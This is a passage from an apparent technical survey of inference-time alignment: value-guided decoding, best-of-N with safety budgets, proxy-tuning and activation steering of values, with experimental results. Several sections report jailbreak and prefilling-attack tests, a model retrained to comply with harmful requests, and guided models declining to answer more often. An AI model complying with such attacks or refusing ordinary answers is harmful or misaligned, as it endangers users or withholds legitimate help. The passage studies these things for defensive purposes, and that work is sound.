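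FUDGE and controlled decoding train a network on the base model's responses to predict how an unfinished response will turn out. Liu and colleagues treat the two as one method and call it FUDGE. Value augmented sampling (VAS) learns from the same kind of data by temporal-difference learning. Its target for each prefix mixes the final score with the network's predictions for longer prefixes, so training depends less on how any one response ended. Integrated Value Guidance uses two value functions. For single words, it uses the difference in log-probability between a small trained model and its untrained version, and for longer blocks, it uses a network trained to predict the score.

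### Training the value function on guided responses

A value function usually learns from the base model's own responses, but guidance makes the text less like those responses. The more the text differs, the fewer relevant examples the value function had in training.

A summarisation test by Liu and colleagues appears to show this. As they strengthened the guidance, the average reward under ARGS, FUDGE and VAS began to fall once the KL divergence, measured per word, passed about 0.4. This was the same reward the methods were designed to raise, so over-optimisation can't explain the fall. A more likely cause is that the scores for unfinished responses had become unreliable.

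Their remedy, Iterative Value Refinement (IVR), adds guided responses to the training:

1. Sample four responses to each prompt from the base model and score them with the reward model.
2. Train the value function to predict each response's score from all of its prefixes.
3. Guide the base model with this value function, sample new responses and score them.
4. Train the value function on the new responses, and repeat steps 3 and 4 if further rounds still help.

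Liu and colleagues used two rounds in most tests.

They applied the value function in two ways. The first, value-guided sampling, multiplies the probabilities of the 20 most likely next words by exp(β × value), where a larger β means stronger guidance. Applying it at every word took 2.7 to 4.4 times as long as applying it at every fourth word, and the results were no better. The second, beam search over short blocks of text, has no penalty for departing from the base model.

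The second round helped much more with conversations than with summaries. For conversations, it raised the average reward with beam search from 2.8 to 3.1, compared with about 2.7 for FUDGE and VAS and 2.1 for ARGS. A third round added only 0.05. For summaries, the base model averaged 3.2, the first round reached 4.25 and the second 4.3. VAS had already reached 4.15, so the mismatch between base and guided responses did little harm there, possibly because the summaries were short, at most 64 tokens.

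### Guided decoding against DPO

Liu and colleagues compared guided decoding with trained models on multi-turn conversations from HH-RLHF. Their base model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate the preferred responses, and a 1-billion-parameter reward model provided the scores that guided decoding. They trained two other models from the same base, one with DPO and one with IPO, a variant that guards against overfitting. GPT-4 then compared each method's responses with the base model's on 300 test prompts.

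| Method | Changes the base model's weights | Win rate against the base model | Training computation per batch (10¹⁵ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | No | 64.9% | 0.25 |
| IPO | Yes | 66.6% | 4 |
| VAS | No | 68.5% | 0.25 |
| DPO | Yes | 72.5% | 4 |
| IVR | No | 77.5% | 2 |

Here a guided model beat one trained with DPO by five points. With 300 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to about 2.5 points. Liu and colleagues averaged over five random seeds, which reduces the noise from sampling responses but not from the choice of prompts. The ranking also depends on a single AI judge, which had to pick a winner every time.

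The last column covers training only, not inference. Once trained, a DPO model needs no extra computation to run, while a guided model has to evaluate its value function throughout every response.

A win rate can miss factual errors, as one of the paper's sample conversations shows. A user asks whether sharks have many bones. The IVR response says they have "a few key bones", though they have none, and concludes that their soft skeletons mean they can't easily go extinct. The response is fluent and friendly, and a reward model that can't check biology has no basis for scoring it lower.

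A third test used general instructions, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already had alignment training, as the base model. IVR again beat FUDGE and VAS, with a win rate of 26.0% on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. A value function trained on this model's responses also worked on related models. It raised the average reward of a 1-billion-parameter model from −7.7 to 3.8, above the unguided 3-billion model's 1.6. It raised the 3-billion model's average to 13.3, above the unguided 8-billion model's 7.7. These scores probably come from the reward model used to train the value function, so they are weak evidence that the small models became as useful as the large ones.

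### How much of the safety gap guidance closes

The same paper's jailbreak test has a more natural target. Liu and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, and an "uncensored" version that someone had retrained to comply. They trained a value function on each model's responses to 4,800 harmful prompts, most of them disguised by known jailbreak techniques, and tested all four pairings of model and value function on 200 more. The LlamaGuard-2 classifier labelled each response safe or unsafe.

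| Base model | No guidance | Value function from the aligned model | Value function from the uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored | 65.3% | 81.0% | 86.2% |
| Aligned | 92.9% | 96.1% | 97.5% |

With the better value function, guidance raised the uncensored model's share of safe responses by 20.9 points. That model had started 27.6 points behind the aligned model, so guidance closed 76% of the gap. Measured against a target of 100% safe responses, it closed 60%. Guidance also took the aligned model about two-thirds of the way from 92.9% to 100%, so training and guidance together did better than either alone, at least on this test.

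The value function trained on the uncensored model's responses worked better for both models. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because those responses were more diverse. A related explanation is that more of them were unsafe, and a value function needs unsafe examples to learn from. If the training prompts resembled the test prompts and each received four responses, the aligned model would have supplied about 1,400 unsafe examples and the uncensored model about 6,700.

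The 76% is a rough figure, because one prompt out of 200 changes it by nearly two points. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, and nobody designed new attacks against the guided models. The paper doesn't name the reward model behind these value functions. If it was LlamaGuard-2, then the same classifier both guided the decoding and scored the results. A model that refused every request would score 100%.

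### The cost to harmless responses

Einbinder and colleagues designed value-filtered decoding to address that last problem. The method draws the next word from the base model as usual and estimates the probability that the finished response will be safe. If the estimate is below a threshold, it rejects the word and draws another. Words above the threshold keep their relative probabilities, so a response that never comes near the threshold is unchanged. The developer uses a sample of safe responses to set the threshold so that the filter interferes with no more than a chosen share of them.

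The filter, ARGS and controlled decoding all used the same value function, whereas in most comparisons the value function differs between methods. Over a range of settings, the filter kept responses closest to the base model's for a given level of safety. Its advantage in helpfulness was smaller, and at some settings it had none.

A second experiment added random errors to the value estimates. These figures are the shares of harmless responses before the errors were added, and the share of safe responses that the filter could alter.

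| Prompts | Base model | Controlled decoding | Filter | Safe responses the filter could alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 45% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 65% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85% |

The filter stayed ahead in 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and error size, even when the errors were twice as large as the normal variation in the estimates. But the settings favoured the filter, because controlled decoding ran at its lowest strength, where it multiplies the odds between any two words by at most 1.22 at each step, while the filter on PKU-SafeRLHF could interfere with 85% of responses that were already safe. The researchers chose these settings to match a theoretical condition, and stronger controlled decoding might have narrowed the difference. The same Llama model also labelled the training data and judged the results, so any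 errors in its assessment of harmlessness would have affected both.

### Best-of-N with a safety budget

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), from Chittepu and colleagues, handles the conflict between helpfulness and safety explicitly. One model scores helpfulness and another scores harmfulness, called the cost. LARA ranks responses by

helpfulness − λ × cost

and looks for the smallest λ that brings the average cost down to a budget set by the developer. The average cost never rises as λ grows, so a simple search finds the answer: try a value, then move up or down. Chittepu and colleagues ran the search on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. The budget limits only the average, so a few very harmful responses can still get through if the rest are mild.

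An evaluation on two 3-billion-parameter models compared LARA with Safe-RLHF and SafeDPO, two training methods built for the same trade-off. For the Llama model, best-of-20 with LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, according to a separate pair of reward and cost models, but Safe-RLHF had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini, rating responses to the same 1,024 prompts, also put Safe-RLHF first and judged best-of-20 comparable to SafeDPO.

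Word-by-word guidance did much worse. ARGS, PARGS and a version of controlled decoding all made the base model less helpful, though more harmless, according to the model-based scores. GPT-4o-mini rated controlled decoding considerably higher. The two evaluators measure different things. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scores from the separate models, so it seems to have rated overall quality both times. It also gave best-of-20 nearly the same ratings at every value of λ, which would hide most of the trade-off that LARA controls.

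Tighter budgets on the Llama model showed the limit of choosing among samples. With no safety penalty, best-of-20 had an average cost of −3.5 (lower is better). A budget of −4 required λ = 0.6, and −4.25 required 1.7. At −4.5, λ jumped to 17, so helpfulness hardly counted. No λ could reach −5, because even choosing the least harmful of every 20 responses would have left the average above that budget, which is a practical example of the coverage problem. Training can go further because it can make rare responses common, whereas best-of-20 can't move the KL divergence past 2.05.

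### Adding words the base model would not choose

Gradient-guided methods try to escape that limit by using the reward model's gradient as well as its score. The gradient estimates how the score would change if a different word stood at a given position, so these methods can propose words that the base model would rarely sample.

Earlier methods of this kind changed words throughout the response and often produced incoherent text. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* describes a method, GGRO, that intervenes only where the base model is very uncertain about the next word. There it uses the gradient to choose and insert one "nudging" word, and the base model then continues to the next uncertain point. GGRO repeats this a few times and keeps the continuation with the highest reward. At the setting the researchers judged best, nudging words made up about 10% of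 a response.

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. In the safety test, an attacker writes the opening words of the model's response so that the model appears to have already agreed to a harmful request.

| Measure | Base model | ARGS | Best-of-64 | GGRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 54.0% | 43.1% | 34.3% | 26.2% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 6.0% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
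| Helpfulness, rated by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.03 | 8.12 | 8.67 | 8.75 |
| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 44.1% | 51.4% | 52.5% | 54.0% |
| Minutes for 100 MMLU-Pro questions | not reported | 1,455 | 1,293 | 367 |

If the target is no successful attacks, GGRO closed 51% of the gap and best-of-64 closed 36%. When the base model proposed the continuations without the gradient, 38% of attacks succeeded instead of 26%, so the gradient accounts for a good part of GGRO's improvement. GGRO's advantage was largest under attack, where good responses are rarest, and small on ordinary helpfulness, where the base model already writes them often.

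With a 3-billion-parameter base model and a weaker reward model, 67.8% of attacks succeeded without adjustment and 59.4% succeeded with GGRO. GGRO therefore closed only 12% of the gap, and best-of-64 closed 3%. Because both models changed at once, the experiment doesn't show which change made the improvement so small.

GGRO also seemed less prone to over-optimisation. With more computing time on MMLU-Pro, best-of-N's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then declined. GGRO's accuracy kept improving over the range tested. However, GGRO tried at most eight continuations at each point, while best-of-N generated up to 48 complete responses, and GGRO's reward levelled off sooner. GGRO may have avoided the decline just because it optimised less.

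Long running times are a practical objection to all of these methods. ARGS took more than 14 minutes per MMLU-Pro question, and GGRO took almost four. On short conversations, GGRO took 252 minutes per 100 prompts, compared with 201 for best-of-64. Better software could reduce these times considerably.

### Training a model for the adjustment it will receive

A developer can combine adjustment with training by applying best-of-N to a trained model, although comparisons treat the two as alternatives. The training should then account for the selection step. Suppose one model always writes adequate responses, while another writes an excellent response half the time and a poor one otherwise. The first may be the better choice for a user who receives a single sample. With best-of-4 and an accurate reward model, the second returns an excellent response 94% of the time.

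In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) prove that ordinary RLHF can produce the best model for any such procedure if the developer first transforms the reward in the right way. Finding the ideal transformation usually takes too much computation, so they use an approximation. They replace each response's score with its percentile u among the base model's responses to the same prompt, estimated from 100 samples, and train on exp(10u). Moving a response from the 90th percentile to the top then adds about 14,000 to its reward, while moving one from the bottom to the 10th percentile adds less than two. The model therefore learns to produce outstanding responses more often, even if its weak ones get no better.

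For safety, they reverse the emphasis and train on −exp(−10u), which rewards improving the worst responses, because an attacker who can try the same request many times needs only one bad response.

Balashankar and colleagues tested InfAlign with PaLM-2, an older Google model, applying best-of-4 to both the trained model and the base model. Compared with the best existing training method, InfAlign's win rate was up to 3% higher on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summaries. Against an attacker with four attempts, it was up to 5% higher on harmlessness. The judge was a larger PaLM-2 model that agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time, so its biases could account for some of these differences.

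InfAlign changes the model's weights, so it still requires training. But it complicates the use of trained models as a target for guided decoding, because a trained model is harder to match with best-of-N than when sampled once, and harder still if it was trained for best-of-N.

### Accurate reward models that guide badly

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it scores the preferred response in a pair above the rejected one. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether accuracy predicts how well a reward model guides decoding. They used ARGS to guide decoding with reward models that learn individual users' preferences.

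Their first measure, policy accuracy, is how often the combined score that ARGS uses, from the base model and reward model together, ranks the preferred response higher. On a summarisation dataset, a reward model's own accuracy was only weakly correlated with its policy accuracy, with a Kendall's τ between 0.08 and 0.31. At 0.31, the more accurate of two reward models also had the higher policy accuracy in about 65% of comparisons. At 0.08, it did in 54%, where chance would give 50%. One reward model ranked about 77% of response pairs correctly by itself, but guidance with it ranked only 50–55% correctly, worse than the base model without guidance.

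Ranking two existing responses is still easier than writing a good one. Rezk and colleagues therefore built a test from researchers' abstracts and the researchers' own titles for them. The model writes a title for each abstract, and the ROUGE-1 score measures how many words the generated title shares with the real one. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter base model. The third column shows how often each reward model scored the responses it had guided higher than unguided ones.

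| Method | Reward model accuracy | Win rate by its own judgement | Overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | 45.5 |
| General reward model | 85.0% | 99.9% | 46.0 |
| General reward model, averaged over words | 84.7% | 84.4% | 38.9 |
| GenARM (trained to score single words) | 83.9% | 99.8% | 45.2 |
| LoRE (personalised) | 65.6% | 73.7% | 46.0 |
| Similar examples in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

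The general reward model and LoRE differ by 19 points in accuracy but produced equally good titles. GenARM improved almost every title by its own scores, but overlap with the real titles fell slightly. Rezk and colleagues point out that earlier studies of guided decoding often measured success with the guiding reward, which hides such failures. This weakness affects IVR's reward curves but not its GPT-4 win rates.

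Selecting among complete responses doesn't remove the problem. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) used four leading general-purpose reward models to choose among 64 samples on nine personalised writing tasks. On some tasks, the best of them achieved at most 23% of the improvement possible with a perfect selector. On one set of scholarly texts, two of the four chose worse responses than a single random draw would have given. A ranking model trained for personalisation was the best selector on all nine tasks, so the samples contained better responses that the general-purpose models missed.

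The most effective method in the title test used no reward model. Rezk and colleagues put eight of the user's past preferences, chosen for their similarity to the new abstract, into the prompt. The best reward models beat these examples with base models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but the examples did better at 3 billion and led by about three points at 7 billion. The reward models had only 0.5 billion parameters, so larger ones might have done better. Shared words are a crude measure of whether a title suits its author, but no method could raise that score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

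## Experiments that transfer the effect of training from small models to large ones

Training a model with 7 billion parameters costs far less than training one with 70 billion. A developer who can't afford to train the large model can train a small one, measure how the training changed its word choices, and apply the same changes to the large model's word choices as it writes. Experiments on this method compare the adjusted large model with one that was trained directly.

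### Proxy-tuning word by word

Proxy-tuning, the method of Liu and colleagues, gives each candidate for the next word the score

large untuned model + (small tuned model − small untuned model).

Suppose the text so far is "If you swallow chewing gum, it", and consider three candidates with invented scores:

| | stays | passes | sticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large untuned model | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Small tuned model | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
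| Small untuned model | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Difference between the small models | −1.0 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Adjusted score | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability before adjustment | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| Probability after adjustment | 18% | 79% | 4% |

On its own, the small tuned model still gives "stays", the start of a popular myth, a higher probability than "passes" (51% to 31%). But training shifted it towards "passes", and applying the same shift to the large model is enough to change its choice.

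Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, explain why the difference can take the place of a reward model. Rearranging the formula for the tilted distribution, the exact solution of the RLHF objective, gives

reward = β × ln(tuned probability / untuned probability),

plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. Any tuned model is therefore the exact solution for some reward, even if its developers never wrote one down. Proxy-tuning, which Mitchell and colleagues call emulated fine-tuning, tilts the large model towards this implicit reward.

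The word-by-word version is only approximate for the large model, because the ratio of tuned to untuned probability is an exact value function for the small untuned model, and the large model would continue the same text differently.

### What the 88% average contains

The best-known result, from 2024, used Llama 2 models, which are now long out of date. Liu and colleagues reported that, on average across five tests, proxy-tuning closed 91% of the gap between the untuned model and Meta's chat version at 13 billion parameters, and 88% at 70 billion. The small models were the 7-billion-parameter chat model and its untuned version. The table breaks down both averages using the published scores, and its last column shows how much of the 70-billion gap the small chat model would close by itself.

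| Test | Untuned 70B | Proxy-tuned 70B | Chat 70B | Gap closed at 70B | Gap closed at 13B | 7B chat alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 95% | 91% |
| Toxic responses | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% | 105% | 107% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 82% | 52% |
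| GSM8K arithmetic | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 77% | 32% |

Counting the 121% as 100% would lower the average for the 70-billion-parameter model to about 83%. More importantly, the small chat model alone closes 76% of the gap on average, so combining it with a model ten times its size closes only about another tenth.

On arithmetic, proxy-tuning also falls further behind the chat model as the large model grows. From 13 to 70 billion parameters, the proxy-tuned score rose from 26.4% to 32.0%, while the chat model's rose from 32.4% to 51.8%.

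A method that closed the whole gap to a trained model would also copy that model's faults. The 70-billion-parameter chat model got 48% of the arithmetic problems and 32% of the multiple-choice questions wrong, and it may have other faults that these tests don't measure.

One such habit seems to be declining to answer. Liu and colleagues multiplied the difference between the small models by a factor between 0.2 and 2. As the factor grew, more of the answers to TruthfulQA were true, but the share of informative answers peaked at a factor of 0.4 and then fell, apparently because the model declined to answer more often. This trade-off explains little of the 121%, because the proxy-tuned 70-billion-parameter model was 6.5 points more truthful than the chat model and only one point less informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct training can damage knowledge that proxy-tuning preserves.

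### Style, refusals and skills

The table suggests that style and refusals transfer well but skills that training builds inside the large model do not. Code fits this pattern. When Liu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained further on code, proxy-tuning at 70 billion parameters closed 32% of the gap on one programming benchmark and 28% on another. On the second benchmark, the proxy-tuned 70-billion-parameter model solved fewer problems than the small code model alone.

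Individual words show a similar pattern. In arithmetic solutions, proxy-tuning raised the probability of the chosen word by an average of 0.131 on the left-hand side of equations, where the model decides what to calculate, and 0.056 on the right-hand side, where only one result is correct. On TruthfulQA, the words that gained the most probability typically appeared in phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "I cannot provide".

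Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They kept all the internal layers of untuned Llama 2 models fixed and changed only the last step, which converts the internal state into word scores. They trained this step to imitate the chat model's next-word probabilities. The adjustment eliminated toxic and harmful responses on their two tests, but on average it recovered only 58% of the chat model's gain in arithmetic and 78% of its gain on TruthfulQA. One adjusted model, asked for the total cost of some pastries, set out the right steps but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894, where the chat model correctly got $694. The training questions came from the same four datasets as the tests, so the adjustment might work less well on other questions.

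Another version learns from the untuned model's highest word scores instead of its internal state, so it can be moved between models. Chen and colleagues trained it on the 7-billion-parameter models and attached it to the 13-billion-parameter one, where it again eliminated toxic and harmful responses but closed only 40% of the arithmetic gap. Further training on a small dataset made the 7-billion-parameter chat model give harmful responses to 96% of harmful questions, and attaching the adjustment reduced this to 8%.

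Another possible explanation for the pattern is that the small chat model was a poor source of arithmetic, since it solved only 23% of the problems. Liu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic, which raised its score to 40.6%. Using that model, proxy-tuning closed 76% of the gap to a 70-billion-parameter model with the same training, compared with 53% with the chat model. The same procedure closed 98% of the gap on trivia questions. Skills can therefore transfer much better when the small model has learned them well.

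The toxicity test may also be too easy to reveal any benefit from training at a larger scale, because the small chat model already produced no toxic responses.

The measured gain also depends on the starting point. Mitchell and colleagues count the small tuned model as 0% and the large tuned model as 100%. On this scale, combining small-scale tuning with a large untuned model achieved nearly 70% of the possible gain in factual accuracy but less of the gain in helpfulness. The small tuned model already has the style of a helpful assistant and gains mostly knowledge from the large model, which is why the pattern appears to be the opposite of the one in the table. The factual scores came from GPT-4, which agreed with human raters only 61% of the time on whether a response contained any error. When the researchers checked 30 of the disagreements themselves, they sided with GPT-4 in 77%.

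*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation and safety failures, reports that researchers have traced some refusals to localised components in particular models. It cautions that these findings don't show that alignment training affects only style, or that safety as a whole is just an added filter.

### Newer models and mathematical reasoning

The strongest evidence that skills can transfer comes from models trained by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied the proxy-tuning formula to such models from the Qwen 2.5 family. The table gives averages over six maths benchmarks. The last column, calculated from the paper's scores, again shows the share of the gap that the small trained model closes by itself.

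| Small models | Large model | Gap closed | Small trained model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 14B | 84% | 69% |
| 7B | 32B | 63% | 30% |
| 14B | 32B | 85% | 65% |

With the 14-billion-parameter models as the source, the share ranged from 62% on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, to 105% on Minerva, a set of science and maths problems. These percentages are approximate because the untuned models always chose the most likely next word, while the other models' scores are averages over 32 random samples.

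To see what the training had changed, Ouyang and colleagues took 50 solutions by the trained 32-billion-parameter model and found that the untuned version would have chosen the same next word 95% of the time. The differences were concentrated in words that start a check, a new approach or a return to an earlier step. Reinforcement learning may therefore have taught the model mainly when to use methods it already had, and a small model can supply that guidance.

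*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) supports this explanation. Its method steers untuned models with vectors that induce particular kinds of reasoning. It recovered about 76% of the performance of four models trained by reinforcement learning, but far less for models trained to imitate another model's solutions. Code may transfer poorly for the same reason, since further training on a large body of code probably adds knowledge that the untuned large model lacks, and a small model's word choices can't supply all of it.

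Other experiments extend the method without measuring how much of a gap it closes. Ouyang and colleagues used 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models to steer the 70-billion-parameter one, which raised its accuracy from 56% to 82% on GSM8K but only from 0% to 2.8% on AIME 2024. The small model's training had included problems from GSM8K, which may explain some of the difference between the two gains. *ProxyThinker* (2025) applies the same formula to reasoning about images. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* reports that the Llama 3.1 model steered by small OLMo 2 models consistently outperformed both the untuned Llama model and the small tuned model, so the method can work across models from different developers. Most of these newer tests have checkable answers, so they are weak evidence about honesty, tact or other values that are harder to score.

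### Changing the strength of alignment

A developer who has already trained a model can use the same arithmetic to change how strongly the training affects it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, calculate each word's score as

untuned score + λ × (tuned score − untuned score),

where both models are the same size. Setting λ to 0 gives the untuned model and 1 gives the tuned one. A value of 2 approximates a model trained with half the KL penalty, because squaring the ratio of tuned to untuned probabilities turns exp(r/β) into exp(2r/β). Developers can therefore try many strengths without retraining, though running two models doubles the time and memory needed for each response.

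The formula is exact for complete responses but not for individual words. In the earlier example with the first words A and B, exact adjustment at β = 0.5 gives A a probability of 80%. Doubling the strength exactly, by setting β = 0.25, raises this to 89%, but doubling it word by word raises it to 94%.

The approximation worked well for models trained to summarise Reddit posts. The researchers compared adjusted models with models retrained at each strength, with λ between 0.5 and 10. The adjusted and retrained models had similar win rates when PaLM 2 was the judge, and both sets of win rates showed that the original training had been too cautious. On another measure, how often a model gives the better of two summaries the higher probability, the adjusted and retrained models diverged as λ rose above 1.

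Increasing the adjustment strength, λ, makes the model follow the reward more closely, whether or not the reward is right. In a test that rewarded only summaries within a certain length range, a higher λ produced more summaries in that range, but their quality fell. In another task, the model had to turn a list of arguments into prose without adding claims. One sample at λ = 2 did this correctly, but at λ = 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and inserted meaningless text.

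A developer can also combine the differences produced by separate kinds of training. Mitchell and colleagues trained one small model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then varied the weight given to each model's difference while generating responses. This traded helpfulness smoothly against harmlessness, and applying the same differences to a 70-billion-parameter model improved the trade-off.

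### Going beyond the trained model

DPO leaves a model with some of the preferences it had before training. If the untuned model is 20 times as likely to give a worse response as a better one, and the learned reward multiplies the odds in favour of the better one by 5, the trained model is still 4 times as likely to give the worse one.

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) counteracts this by choosing the word whose probability DPO increased by the largest factor. To keep the text coherent, it considers only words that the trained model makes at least a tenth as likely as its top choice. Suppose DPO changes the probabilities of three words from 70%, 10% and 0.1% to 60%, 30% and 4%. Ordinary greedy decoding picks the first word because it is still the most likely. Alignment-Aware Decoding excludes the third, which is below the 6% threshold, and picks the second, which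 has tripled in probability. This is equivalent to raising λ without limit while restricting the choice to plausible words.

The researchers tested Alignment-Aware Decoding on four Llama and Qwen models and six preference datasets. They trained each model on a tenth of the preference data and scored responses with a stronger reward model. The method achieved the highest average reward in all 24 combinations, ahead of greedy decoding, best-of-2 and a version of emulated fine-tuning. With OLMo 2 models, which another team had trained, it closed 132% of the reward gap between the untuned and DPO models at 7 billion parameters and 119% at 13 billion. GPT-4 chose its responses over the DPO model's greedy ones 72% and 75% of the time.

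The method's advantage depends on how the developers trained the model. In the main experiments, Berdoz and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights instead, the method had the highest reward in 8 of 12 combinations, and its lead was usually smaller. Results were mixed for models trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The method also runs at about half the speed of greedy decoding on a single chip.

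Human raters favoured Alignment-Aware Decoding less often than the automatic judges did. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on one of the datasets, the reward model rated the method above greedy decoding 72% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 76% of the time. People comparing responses from a model of the same size, trained on the same dataset, preferred the method 59% of the time. The study collected 502 human judgements across four comparisons. If it divided them evenly, the 59% has a standard error of more than four percentage points, so the human preference over greedy decoding is barely distinguishable from chance.

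## Experiments that steer expressed values through prompts and activations

Most of the methods described so far need a reward model or a small trained model. A developer who has neither can write an instruction that describes the intended value, or collect examples of text that expresses it. Such steering often changes a single answer considerably, but it works less well over a whole conversation, especially when the user pushes the model in the opposite direction.

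### Steering with a vector or a reminder

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is a common form of the activation steering introduced earlier. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to emphasise security over self-direction. She records the model's activations at one layer on texts that express each value, and the steering vector is

a = average activation on security texts − average activation on self-direction texts.

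While the model writes, the software replaces each activation h at that layer with

h′ = h + α · a,

and the later layers process the result. A larger α steers harder, and a negative α steers towards self-direction. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the averages are (2, 1) and (0, 2), the vector is (2, −1), and with α = 3 an activation of (1, 1) becomes (7, −2). The model may never produce an activation like that by itself, which is why strong steering can break the text.

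*Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) compares CAA with three alternatives. One of them, soft CAA, multiplies the steering strength α by σ(−h · a), so it steers less when the activation already points towards the target. In one example, it applies 27% of the full strength to an activation of (1, 1) and 95% to an activation of (−1, 1).

The other two methods use text. One is a system prompt, a standing instruction like those commercial chatbots use. The other adds reminders based on a separate language model's rating of each response, from −2 (strongly favours the opposing value) to 2 (strongly favours the target value). A score of −1 triggers a mild reminder to restore the emphasis on the target value, and −2 triggers a firmer one.

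### Ten turns with a user who pushes back

Liscio and colleagues took the values they studied from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle with conflicting ones opposite each other. They chose two conflicts: self-direction against security, and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power. Safety tests have one right direction, but reasonable people can favour either side of these conflicts, so a useful method has to steer in both directions.

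Each conflict had five scenarios. In one, the user wonders whether to leave a stable job for freer but less predictable work. In another, a manager can spend a limited budget on her own department or on something that benefits the whole organisation. The researchers wrote the user's first message, and another language model, Gemma 4, generated the rest of the user's messages in each ten-turn conversation. The assistants were Qwen3-14B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, all much smaller than today's leading models.

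The experiment had seven conditions. In one, neither the user nor the assistant was steered. In two, only the user pushed, towards one value or the other. In the other four, the researchers also steered the assistant, either in the same direction as the user or in the opposite one. Running every combination with five random seeds produced 2,850 conversations.

The researchers measured the values in each response with a linear probe, a simple formula that converts the model's activations into a score for each of the ten values. They trained it on about 67,000 labelled texts. Given one text that expressed a value and one that didn't, the probe scored the first higher 82–84% of the time. On texts with graded labels, its scores had a rank correlation of about 0.65 with the labels overall, but only 0.24–0.30 for power. The result for each turn is the difference between the scores for the two opposing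 values, each standardised against the training texts.

This measure has several weaknesses. A change in the difference doesn't show which value rose or fell. A difference of zero doesn't indicate neutrality, only that both scores are equally far from their averages on the training texts. The researchers trained the probe on standalone texts rather than conversations, and didn't check its scores against human judgements of the conversations. The steering vectors came from the same texts as the probe, so both may share biases from those texts. However, the researchers removed the vector before measuring, so it could not raise the score directly.

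Without steering, all three models favoured self-direction over security and, less strongly, universalism over power. When only the user pushed towards a value, the assistant usually moved towards it too. Also steering the assistant towards that value added little for Qwen and the smaller Llama model, though prompts had some further effect on the larger Llama model.

When the assistant and the user pulled in opposite directions, the average score favoured the model's original preference in 39 of 48 cases. The researchers were steering the assistant against that preference in 24 of the 48, so this steering can have prevailed in at most nine of those 24. However, steering counts as a failure here even if it moved a strongly biased model's score most of the way to zero.

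The next table covers the conversations in which both the assistant's steering and the user pushed towards the value the model favoured less. The first number in each cell is the change in the score between the first and last turns, where a positive number means the model drifted back towards its original preference. The second is a coherence rating out of 100 from another language model. Without steering, Qwen scored about 84 for coherence and the Llama models about 93.

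| Target and model | System prompt | Reminders | CAA | Soft CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, Qwen 14B | +0.41; 83 | +0.13; 78 | −0.98; 61 | −0.05; 79 |
| Power, Llama 8B | +1.15; 93 | +0.18; 93 | −0.13; 85 | −0.11; 93 |
| Power, Llama 70B | +0.94; 93 | +0.56; 93 | −0.44; 92 | −0.12; 93 |
| Security, Qwen 14B | −0.09; 79 | −0.39; 81 | −0.06; 25 | −0.86; 46 |
| Security, Llama 8B | +1.25; 93 | +1.04; 93 | −0.48; 29 | −0.37; 74 |
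| Security, Llama 70B | +0.89; 93 | +0.92; 93 | −0.14; 79 | −0.14; 84 |

System prompts kept the text fluent, but their effect on the Llama models faded. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the prompt first moved the score towards power, but by the seventh turn the score had crossed back to universalism, even though the user was also arguing for power. Reminders prevented that reversal but did little better than a plain system prompt when the target was security.

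Activation steering reverted less, but part of that stability is an artefact. At the lowest coherence scores, the model repeated itself until it reached the output limit, and repetitive text produces nearly constant probe scores. The Llama models steered towards power are better evidence of stability, because their text stayed mostly coherent and their scores still didn't drift back.

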